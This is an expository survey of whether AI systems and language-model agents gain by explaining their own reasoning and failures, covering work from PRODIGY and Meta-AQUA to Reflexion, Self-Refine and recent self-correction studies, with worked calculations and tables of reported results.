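A system that only deduces can gain knowledge only from outside. Other systems can guess. In an extreme case that Dietterich imagines, a program generates random strings, reads them as sentences in logic, and accepts each sentence that is consistent with those it has already accepted. On his definition, its knowledge grows without any input. But consistency doesn't make the accepted sentences true, and an agent that stored every explanation consistent with its earlier notes would have the same weakness.

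Dietterich also found that whether a system gains knowledge depends on where one draws its boundary. At the knowledge level, a chess grandmaster knows no more than a novice who has just heard the rules. He thought this unsatisfying, so he divided the grandmaster into a part that could search through every possible game and a store of familiar positions, which gains knowledge over the years even though the grandmaster as a whole does not.

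A language-model agent can be divided in the same way. When the coding agent works out a consequence and saves it, its notes contain something new, even though the model could have derived it again. This kind of self-explanation is useful if deriving the lesson was slow or unreliable and looking it up is fast and reliable.

### When learned rules cost more than they save

Looking things up also takes time. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) studied this in PRODIGY, a program that planned by searching through sequences of actions. PRODIGY explained its good and bad choices and turned the explanations into rules about what to choose in similar situations. At each later choice, it then had to check which rules applied. As rules accumulated, checking them could take longer than the searching they saved, which became known as the utility problem.

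Suppose a correct rule takes one millisecond to check, and the program checks it at 1,000 choices while solving a problem. If the rule applies ten times and saves 50 milliseconds each time, the checks take one second but save only half a second, so learning the rule makes the program half a second slower on that problem.

Minton's solution was to estimate each rule's utility, meaning the search time it saved minus the time it took to use, and to delete rules that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's 1988 book on the system, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to the speedup from rules written by hand. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Most of the useful rules came from explaining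 failed choices and conflicts between goals rather than successes.

The method didn't work on every problem. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, traced its success to problems for which PRODIGY could find non-recursive explanations, which don't contain a smaller copy of the thing they explain. His theory also predicted that, in some cases, a program could match PRODIGY by analysing the problem's definition in advance. In those cases, PRODIGY learned nothing from explaining its experience that it couldn't have learned from the definition alone.

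Zito-Wolf thought proof was too strict a standard for explanation because it excludes rules of thumb and generalisations from experience. He pointed to a looser version by DeJong and Mooney (1986), in which a program matches an example to schemas, or outlines of familiar situations. A language model's explanations are looser still and can go beyond anything the agent could prove, so the agent needs some other way to find the false ones.

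### A program that explained its own reasoning failures

Cox and Ram's program Meta-AQUA, described in *Introspective multistrategy learning* (1999), came much closer to self-explanation. It read short computer-generated stories and tried to explain the odd events in them, while keeping a trace of its own reasoning. When an explanation failed, the program matched the trace against stored patterns of reasoning failure to find the cause. It then set goals for changing its knowledge and planned the order in which to run several learning methods.

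In one story, a police dog barked at a vase. This was an anomaly for Meta-AQUA because its existing knowledge was that dogs bark only at living things. The program learned a new explanation, that dogs bark when they detect contraband. In the next story, a dog barked at a rug. Meta-AQUA retrieved nothing, because it had filed the new explanation under containers and a rug isn't a container. It later read that the dog had barked because it detected marijuana.

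The trace recorded a memory search that came back empty, but the trace alone didn't show whether Meta-AQUA had never had the explanation or had failed to find it. The program could tell only when it tried to store the explanation and found the old one. It merged the two and filed the result under hiding places. The fact about dogs came from the story, which served as outside feedback. The diagnosis added no facts about dogs, but it made it easier for Meta-AQUA to find one it already had.

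Cox and Ram tested the program on six sequences of stories, 166 in total. It earned a point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, a second for giving any answer, and a third if the researchers judged the answer correct. The full version averaged 93.67 points per sequence. A version that diagnosed its failures but ran its learning methods in random order averaged 76.00, and one that never learned averaged 46.67. In one sequence of 24 stories, the full version gave 25 correct answers, the random-order version gave 7, and the version that never learned gave 1.

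These results are better evidence for planning what to learn than for explaining failures. Both learning versions explained their failures, and Cox and Ram left testing a version that set learning goals without a diagnosis for later work. The order mattered because learning methods can interfere with one another. If a program deletes its weakest beliefs before strengthening those that have proved right, it loses some it should have kept. On one story, the random-order version scored six points, one fewer than the version that never learned.

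The diagnosis also took a lot of computation. Cox and Ram suggest that when a failure's cause is too hard to find, an agent may do better to carry on without looking for it.

### Judging answers better than producing them

Another idea in Dietterich's paper has become important for language models. He described a problem solver as a generator, which proposes solutions, and a test, which recognises correct ones. To sort ten numbers, a naive generator could produce all 3,628,800 possible orders, and a test could pick out the one in which the numbers rise. The test contains knowledge that the generator lacks. If a programmer moves part of that knowledge into the generator, so that it always puts the smallest number first, only 362,880 orders are left to try, a tenth as many, even though the system as a whole has gained no knowledge.

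For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well it produces answers and how well it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A model that rarely finds a proof may still detect an invalid step in one.

The benefit is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that its critic accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts. If the agent keeps only accepted answers, then:

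$$\text{accuracy among kept answers} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, so that 100 answers include 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Kept: right | Kept: wrong | Accuracy among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 54 | 12 | about 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 30 | 28 | about 52% |

The critic helps only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts both at the same rate, it discards answers without raising the share that are right. If it accepts wrong answers more often, it lowers that share.

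The 82% is also accuracy among kept answers, and the agent has rejected the other 34. Whether retrying those tasks helps depends on how the model's 60% accuracy is spread across tasks. If the model has a 60% chance on every task and its tries are independent, it can retry until the critic accepts an answer, and 82% of its final answers will be right. If the model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, the critic will never see a right answer to the unsolved tasks, so retrying until it accepts something brings final accuracy back to 60%.

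An explanation can make the critic's verdicts better or worse. It may expose a step that the critic can check, leading it to reject more wrong answers, or it may just make every answer more convincing. Suppose 60% of the agent's answers are right, and without explanations the critic accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. About 86% of the answers it accepts are then right. If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, that share falls to about 69%, even though the critic accepts more of the right answers than before.

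In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers. They compared several ways of asking a model to judge its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With multiple-choice verdicts, the Qwen 1.5 model with 7 billion weights gained 7.46% in relative terms, while the versions with 14 billion and 32 billion lost 6.09% and 2.30%.

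When the same three models reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict, they gained 3.98%, 1.79% and 3.07%. Written reasoning made two harmful critics mildly useful and made the best critic worse. These models are small and old by current standards, but the negative figures show that having a model judge its own work can give worse results than skipping that step.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

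If a model's critic has no outside information, its judgement must come from something the model already holds. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call the process of drawing this out sharpening. They define a self-reward, $r_{\text{self}}$, which is a score for each response that comes from the model itself, such as the probability the model gives to that response. Sharpening shifts the model towards responses with a higher self-reward. Taken to its limit, it returns the highest-scoring response $y$ to a request $x$:

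$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and divides the rest among many wrong answers, none of them above 10%. Always picking the model's most probable answer raises the agent's accuracy on that question from 40% to 100%, without any new information from outside. But if one wrong answer has 40% and the right one has 30%, the same procedure reduces accuracy from 30% to zero.

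Huang and colleagues say that nothing guarantees in advance that a self-reward will track quality, but they take the success of earlier self-improvement methods as strong evidence that it often does. They conclude that models have "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract computationally. An agent can't score every possible response because there are too many. One alternative is to train the model on its own high-scoring responses, so that it produces similar ones on the first try. This is close to what Dietterich described, with knowledge moving from the test into the generator.

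Self-improvement should slow down as the generator catches up with the verifier. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that improvement comes from the gap between the two, and build a mathematical model of training based on that conjecture. By fitting the model to experimental results, they can estimate how far a particular language model will improve on its own.

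*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" and that models' verification of their own work is fragile. One possible reason is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it rechecks its own work. If the first critic in the table rechecks its 66 accepted answers and repeats its verdicts, accuracy stays at 82%. A second critic with the same error rates, but errors independent of the first's, would raise it to about 93%. Training that uses the model's own judgements as a reward also relies on the model as its critic.

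### What outside feedback adds

A test result, a measurement or a person's correction can give the agent information that didn't follow from its weights and context. The amount may be small, since a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions while writing a program, the program fails its test, and exactly one decision caused the failure, with each equally likely. Identifying that decision takes $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, so the failure alone isn't enough.

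An explanation can help an agent choose which feedback to get next. Suppose one of the agent's 20 decisions made a test fail. If the agent changes one decision at a time and reruns the test, it will need 10.5 reruns on average to find the fault. If an explanation correctly narrows the possible causes to four, and the agent tries those first, the average falls to 2.5. If the explanation points to the wrong four, the agent wastes four reruns before it starts on the other 16, and the average rises to 12.5.

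The explanation therefore saves time if the true fault is among its four suspects more than 20% of the time, since:

$$0.2 \times 2.5 + 0.8 \times 12.5 = 10.5$$

Four suspects chosen at random from 20 would include the fault 20% of the time. So the explanation can be wrong quite often and still be useful, as long as it beats chance and the test is reliable enough to reject the bad suggestions.

An explanation also has to improve on systematic search. If the agent can check its work at intermediate points, it can test halfway through, discard the half that works, and repeat. This finds the fault in at most five checks without any explanation. Explanations are more useful when only the final result is visible, as when a customer rejects a finished report or a robot drops a cup after a long series of movements.

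## Does written reflection help an agent whose weights stay fixed?

An explanation that identifies the likely causes of a failure can save an agent many attempts. A model with fixed weights can't store the explanation in them, so it has to write the explanation down and reread it before the next attempt. Reflexion and Self-Refine, both from 2023, established this approach and reported large gains. Much of the debate since then has been about how each system detected its failures.

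### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an agent from four parts:

1. An actor, which is a language model that attempts the task and leaves a record of what it did and observed.
2. An evaluator, which scores the attempt, often with nothing more than pass or fail.
3. A self-reflection model, which reads the record and the score, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time.
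4. A memory, which holds the latest one to three of these accounts and puts them in the actor's context for the next attempt.

The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts.

One experiment used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. The environment signalled only when a task was complete, so an attempt counted as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. A GPT-3 agent that wrote reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. A comparison agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents had the same feedback and the same chances to retry, so this is fairly good evidence that reflection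 helps.

Some of the advantage may come from remembering facts, though, rather than explaining failures. In one task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on the first desk and picked up the mug, but then went to the second desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That was a poor diagnosis, since it had found the lamp and then left it. But it also noted that the lamp was on the first desk. On the next attempt, it went straight there, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

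Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of memory from that of explanation on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. An agent that could see its latest attempt and a reflection on it scored eight points higher than one that could see only the attempt. But the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which an agent at work wouldn't have.

For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent's tests were the likely cause, because it stopped work as soon as they passed. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

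Shinn and colleagues also removed the tests and the reflections separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Agent runs its own tests | Agent writes reflections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 (60%) |
| No | Yes | 26 (52%) |
| Yes | No | 30 (60%) |
| Yes | Yes | 34 (68%) |

Without tests, the reflecting agent couldn't tell when its program was already right, so it kept editing and broke some correct ones. Tests without reflections didn't help either, because the agent's repairs didn't address the errors the tests had caught. This result fits the argument for self-explanation, since explanation helped only when the agent could tell better from worse. But the difference was only four problems out of 50, which could be due to chance.

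Reflexion also failed to help in some tests. On WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop for a product that fits a request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful. StarChat-beta, a weaker model, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection.

### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it using that criticism, for up to four rounds. The model alone decides whether the answer needs more work, with no outside evaluator.

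Across seven tasks and three models, the average gain was about 20 percentage points, but gains varied widely. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT was a weak critic of its own mathematics. It approved its answers in 94% of cases, although only about 75% were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics was more than five points.

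Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the content of the criticism mattered. They compared revisions based on specific criticism, such as advice to avoid repeating a calculation inside a loop, with revisions based on a generic instruction to make the code more efficient and revisions made without any criticism.

| Task | Specific criticism | Generic criticism | No criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
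| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific criticism gave the best results in all three tasks, but it beat the generic instruction by less than three points in two of them. People also preferred the refined outputs to all four unrefined alternatives, so producing more drafts doesn't explain the whole benefit.

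### What happens without the right answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how far such gains depended on outside feedback. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in view, for at most two rounds. In one version, a program checked each answer against the correct one and ended the loop once the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. GPT-4 did as follows on samples of 100 or 200 questions:

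| Questions | First answer | With correct answers as a guide | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

The correct answers helped partly by keeping the model from changing answers that were already right. On multiple-choice questions, they also let it eliminate options. With their help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, but random guessing could produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so four remain once the first is marked wrong. Trying two of those at random would find the right one half the time. That would correct half of the 24.2% the model got wrong, bringing the score to 87.9% without any reflection.

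Without help, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on the same questions after one round of reviewing its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking a model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another. The wording of the request mattered. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K after one round when told that its answer might be right or wrong and that it should report serious problems. When asked simply to verify its answer and explain, it scored 91.0%, a loss of one question in 200. None of the wordings they tried raised accuracy.

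A model can use extra computation better by answering a question several times and taking the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. On GSM8K, self-consistency with three answers raised GPT-3.5's score from 76.7% to 82.5%. One round of self-correction also takes three model calls, but it lowered the score of a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 75.1%. With nine responses, self-consistency scored 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model scored 83.0%.

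Huang and colleagues found that Self-Refine's gain on one task came largely from making the instructions clearer. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt didn't clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the criticism step checked for missing ones. Self-Refine had raised coverage of the given words from 44% to 67%. When the initial prompt asked for all the words, coverage was 81.8% before refinement and 75.1% after it.

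In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found unfair tests of self-correction across the field. They consider a test fair if it gives the model its best chance on the first answer and doesn't use information that would be unavailable in practice. Among studies up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only criticism it had been prompted to write. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a program, and after training on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000.

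Kamoi and colleagues find that models revise well when the criticism is reliable but have trouble writing reliable criticism. The exceptions they describe are tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Filtering helps only if the critic accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and on such tasks it does so by a wide margin.

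### Are newer models better at correcting themselves?

Today's reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they often check and change their work along the way. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that adding self-correction methods to such models brings only marginal gains and requires extra computation. It suggests that the models already correct much of what they can during their first answer. The paper counts DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1, which fits that description more clearly.

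Results from 2026 vary by task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tested how well open reasoning models revise their answers without outside feedback. Revision raised a 7-billion-weight model's score by about 11 points on Corr2Cause, which asks what causes follow from a set of correlations. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-20b improved a little, but an 8-billion-weight model lost nearly two points. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues against asking whether self-correction works in general, because models can check some things, such as whether an answer meets explicit constraints, much better than others.

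Longer reflection isn't necessarily better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small language models, including reasoning models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy. This is only a correlation, and harder questions probably cause both.

The Corr2Cause result shows that language models can sometimes correct their own reasoning. But asking a frozen model to review its answer once more, with no new information, still isn't a dependable way to raise accuracy. The tests mostly used small or open models, so they are weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which may be considerably better critics.

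### Reflection against plain repetition

Outside feedback makes reflection look useful, but it also makes plain repetition useful. In the earlier example, an agent that solved 40% of tasks on one try solved 64% in two independent tries without reflecting. It would solve 78% in three tries and 92% in five, so reflection has a higher baseline to beat when the agent gets more attempts.

A reflecting agent needs a lower score to beat plain repetition when the agent tends to fail the same tasks again. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. It solves 40% on the first try, but only 48% within two tries. A reflecting agent that reached 55% would beat that, but it would lose to plain repetition if each try had an independent 40% chance of solving any task, because two tries would then solve 64%.

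*VRL-Bench* (2026) measured how much an agent improves by retrying alone in the settings where Shinn and colleagues had tested Reflexion. An agent without notes improved from 36% on the first try to 50% over later ones, recovering 14 questions it had first got wrong. If its tries had been independent, it would have reached 59% after a single retry, so it was repeating many of its mistakes. Even so, its 14-point gain is larger than the 12 points Reflexion added to GPT-4's score on HotPotQA. Shinn and colleagues had reported that none of their comparison agents ever recovered a failed HotPotQA question by retrying, which made reflection look better than it would against this agent.

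*VRL-Bench* also separated the effect of writing notes from the effect of reading them. The agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but the scaffold randomly hid the notes from some of its later attempts. Reflection's early advantage didn't always last over more attempts, and agents that always saw their notes didn't always do best, possibly because a note commits the agent to one approach. That saves time if the approach is sound, but if it isn't, the agent may do better to start afresh.

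There are similar doubts about open-ended work. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, to supply test questions without copying existing ones. Reflection raised pass rates, and of the several kinds tested, asking models to explain their failure raised them most on average. However, the advantage of explaining was not statistically significant for six of the eight models. Two other kinds of reflection did not differ significantly from simply trying again.

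The strongest evidence that the content matters comes from *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model to reflect and then replaces its reflections with other text. These are the scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Reflection in the model's context | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.8% |
| Its own, with the words shuffled | 66.2% |
| One from an unrelated problem | 66.5% |
| A generic template | 67.8% |
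| Its own | 73.3% |

The shuffled reflections were as long as the real ones, so extra text doesn't account for the gain. The model needed a coherent reflection on the problem at hand. But *SRPO* changes the weights, and a model trained to use good reflections may depend on them more than a frozen one would.

Frozen models vary in how well they reflect. *R³L* (2026) compared reflection-guided retries with first attempts before and during training. Before training, retries gained almost nothing in most settings, including with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and a 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop. A more capable model earned about 40% higher rewards on its retries before training. Similarly, Shinn and colleagues failed to improve StarChat-beta through reflection, and Madaan and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B often repeated its answer even after correct criticism.

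### Do the lessons work on new tasks?

Most of these experiments let an agent retry the task it had just failed. A note that the lamp is on the first desk helps with that retry, but not with a task in another house. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) asked whether reflections help with tasks the agent hasn't seen.

The researchers used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. One copy, the actor, attempted a batch of three or five tasks once each. The other, the reflector, read the records of those attempts and rewrote the actor's standing instructions. The actor then attempted a new batch, and the cycle repeated for ten turns. The researchers scored each new set of instructions on a fixed set of held-out tasks.

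They also trained the reflector, while the actor's weights stayed fixed. During training, the reflector studied a batch and proposed several sets of instructions. The actor then replayed the batch under each set, and its success rate was the reflector's reward. So that the reflector couldn't succeed just by memorising good instructions, the researchers tested it on types of task it had never trained on. In ALFWorld, for example, it trained on heating and cleaning objects, and was tested on tasks that included cooling them.

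In one case, the actor kept failing to cool things, and the trained reflector wrote that the actor should consider places like the fridge. With batches of three, the success rate on cooling tasks was 13.3% under the starting instructions, 42.4% with an untrained reflector, and 49.2% with a trained one.

Those gains are somewhat flattering. Shalev and colleagues picked the best of the ten sets of instructions using the same held-out tasks on which they reported its score, so luck favours the winner. Their figures allow a rough correction. The score of the starting instructions varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points on the cooling tasks. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Ten rewrites that were no better than the original would therefore produce a winner with a score of about $13.3 + 1.54 \times 4.3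 \approx 20\%$. The same calculation for every task type, with batches of five, gives:

| Task type | Starting instructions | Best of ten by luck | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, cool an object | 13.3% | about 20% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld, place two objects | 27.7% | about 38% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack, dark room | 35.0% | about 46% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
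| MiniHack, read an item | 29.1% | about 39% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack, put on an item | 24.8% | about 33% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack, zap a wand | 10.4% | about 19% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

MiniHack is a set of small grid-based games. The untrained reflector, the fully frozen case, clearly did better than chance on cooling, and perhaps on zapping, but not on the other tasks. On putting on an item, its best instructions scored below the average for the starting ones, so most of its rewrites probably made the instructions worse. The trained reflector came out ahead on all six task types, though by less than four points on four of them. Comparing the two reflectors is fairer because both had ten chances. Training helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of task type and batch size.

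Shalev and colleagues also report that the instructions kept improving after the fourth turn, the last one the reflector saw in training. But they tracked the best score so far, which can't go down. In the four groups of experiments, between 32.5% and 55% of the winning instructions appeared after the fourth turn, compared with the 60% expected if all ten turns were equally good.

Transfer between the two environments was mixed. A reflector trained only on MiniHack in batches of five beat the untrained one on four of six ALFWorld task types, but one trained in batches of three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six. Shalev and colleagues think the smaller batches gave it too few successes to learn from.

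Another way to get lessons that generalise is to collect many failures before writing anything. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MARS. An analyser model compares each wrong answer with the correct one and records the topic, the kind of question, the kind of error and its root cause. If several things went wrong, it classifies the error by where the reasoning first diverged. MARS then groups the failures by topic and question type. For each group, it writes principles that warn against common errors and procedures that give steps to follow. For calculations about heat, a principle might be never to mix Celsius and kelvin, and a procedure might begin by listing the known quantities with their units. MARS does all of this in one pass and adds the advice to a frozen model's instructions.

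The best version of MARS uses a separate set of questions to choose which kind of advice to give for each category. On new questions, this raised gpt-3.5-turbo's scores with step-by-step reasoning from 74.5 to 81.6 on the reading test DROP and from 65.8% to 70.5% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4o using Self-Refine went from 4.6% to 7.1%.

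More advice wasn't always better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-3.5-turbo with Self-Refine scored 36.4%. Adding principles raised this to 38.2% and adding procedures raised it to 40.9%, but adding both lowered it to 32.7%. Other GPQA results are hard to interpret because the model scored only 11.8% without Self-Refine or step-by-step reasoning, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Something other than a lack of scientific knowledge must have lowered that score, perhaps answers in an unusable format, and almost any advice might have fixed the problem.

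MARS depends heavily on outside feedback because it needs the correct answers both to diagnose failures and to choose the advice. Hou and colleagues' main comparison leaves out an agent that sees some solved questions in its context. That agent would use the same correct answers without explanations of the failures, so comparing it with MARS would show whether the explanations add anything.

Agents that work for weeks have to decide which lessons to keep. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, warn that an agent's reflections on its own steps may be "noisy or unfaithful", and their system, MSCE, therefore weights them by the final result of the task. Each step $t$ gets a value $V_t$:

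$$V_t = \alpha_t R + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\gamma\, V_{t+1}$$

$R$ is the final feedback, $\gamma$ is a discount below 1, and $\alpha_t$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how concrete and well supported the reflection on that step is. A step with an excellent reflection gets the full $R$, while a step with an empty one gets only a discounted share of the next step's value. MSCE turns a lesson into a reusable skill only if several episodes support it and steps that used it had higher values than other steps. Minton's program PRODIGY similarly deleted rules that took more time to check than they saved. Because a language model assigns $\alpha_t$, a reflection can still score highly just for being well written.

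Such filtering seems worthwhile. On EvoAgentBench's software-engineering tasks, an agent with no stored experience solved 38.5%. EverOS and EvoSkill, two other systems that reuse experience, each solved only 26.9%, while MSCE solved 53.9%. These percentages correspond to 10, 7 and 14 of 26 tasks, so the ranking could easily change with a larger set. But stored lessons can clearly fail to help, as the coding agent's note about date intervals would when the agent reached the hotel bookings.

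### How reflections go wrong

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed to improve a program or a mathematical answer. In 33% of them, the criticism misidentified where the error was. In 61%, it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good criticism badly. In a third of 35 successful cases, the model improved its output even though the criticism was partly wrong.

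A model can misidentify its mistake and still correct its answer. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Christina is buying gift bags for a party and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends and the bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, for $24. GPT-3.5 first reduced the guests to 12, then multiplied by 0.75 again, and answered $18. In its review, it said its mistake was stating that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which was true and came from the question. The real mistake was adjusting for the absent guests twice. Its new answer was still $24, so a score based only on answers would count this as successful reflection. If the agent had saved the diagnosis as a lesson, it would have learned to distrust a correct figure.

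Other reflections are too general to change anything. In a MiniHack game where the actor had to find an item and read it, Shalev and colleagues' trained reflector identified reading as important. It then instructed the actor to pick the item up or read it, "depending on the situation", so the actor still had to decide when to do each, which it had been getting wrong.

A model can also describe a rule correctly and then break it. In one case from *Illusions of reflection*, o4-mini chose an existing test question even as it wrote that it mustn't copy one. Of 567 attempts after reflection, 85% repeated the same category of failure, more than chance would predict.

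A model can notice that something is wrong and still fail to fix it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark based on picture puzzles, separates cases where the model doesn't think of a better answer from cases where it thinks of one but doesn't adopt it. More reflection might help in the first case, but in the second the model needs a better way to choose between answers.

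## Does training on its own explanations make a model better?

Training can put a lesson into a model's weights, so that the model acts on it without retrieving a note. But an explanation doesn't determine how the weights should change, so researchers have had to choose what to reward or have the model imitate. Some reward explanations that a second model can use. Others train the model on an explanation together with the action it supports, or turn the explanation into a score. One group trained a model only on its explanations.

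### A critic that works from the explanation

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct early test in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, mainly on image classifiers. In their system, a learner classifies images, and a critic judges the learner's explanations by using them to attempt the same task. For example, an explanation of why an image shows a seven counts as useful if it helps the critic recognise a seven.

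The method has four steps:

1. Fit. The learner trains on labelled images in the usual way.
2. Explain. The learner explains its decisions on a set of images, which may be some of its training images or a separate set.
3. Reflect. The critic uses the explanations to work out the class of each image, and its success or failure becomes the feedback.
4. Revise. The learner trains again, on the original task and the critic's feedback together.

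The last three steps can repeat. In the revise step, the learner minimises a combined loss:

$$L = l_B + \lambda\, l_{\text{expl}}$$

Here $l_B$ measures the learner's errors on the images, $l_{\text{expl}}$ measures how poorly its explanations helped the critic, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $l_{\text{expl}}$. Keeping $l_B$ in the loss should discourage explanations that help the critic but that the learner doesn't use in its own decisions.

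In one version, the learner and critic are both small convolutional networks, a standard type of network for images. The explanation is a map that gives each pixel a number:

$$e = x \cdot \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the pixel's value, and $f_y(x)$ is the learner's output for the correct class, $y$. The derivative measures how much that output would change if the pixel changed slightly. The critic trains on these maps for one pass through the data, and its average error goes back to the learner. Stammer and colleagues set $\lambda$ to at least 100, which gave the explanations a lot of weight.

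A second version uses rules as explanations. It converts an image into a list of concepts, such as wing colour and size, and proposes rules such as "a small bird with blue wings is a bluebird". The critic scores each rule by estimating how much better it fits images of that class than images of other classes. A rule that fits 90% of bluebirds and 30% of other birds would score 0.6. The learner then trains to rely on the best rule for each class.

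These are some of the results, as accuracy on test images:

| Training data | Usual training | With self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, 3,000 digits | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| ChestMNIST, 78,000 chest X-rays | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| CUB-10, 300 bird photographs | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| CUB-10, 30 bird photographs | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| DecoyMNIST, misleading images only | 63.5% | 79.0% |
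| ColorMNIST, misleading images only | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| ColorMNIST, some images not misleading | 87.2% | 46.0% |

Across four datasets, self-explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points with the full training sets and by 2.1 to 2.6 points with smaller ones. The bird results come from the version with rules, and the other results from the version with maps. On the full MNIST set, accuracy fell slightly and the number of errors rose by about half. Accuracy also fell with only 30 bird photographs, and Stammer and colleagues suggest that the critic may have picked a bad rule and imposed it on the learner.

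They also replaced the critic with one that guessed at random. On 3,000 MNIST digits, accuracy was 93.1%, slightly below the 93.8% from usual training. On the birds, accuracy also fell back to roughly the level of usual training. The benefit therefore depended on the critic's judgements, and the extra training term alone didn't produce it.

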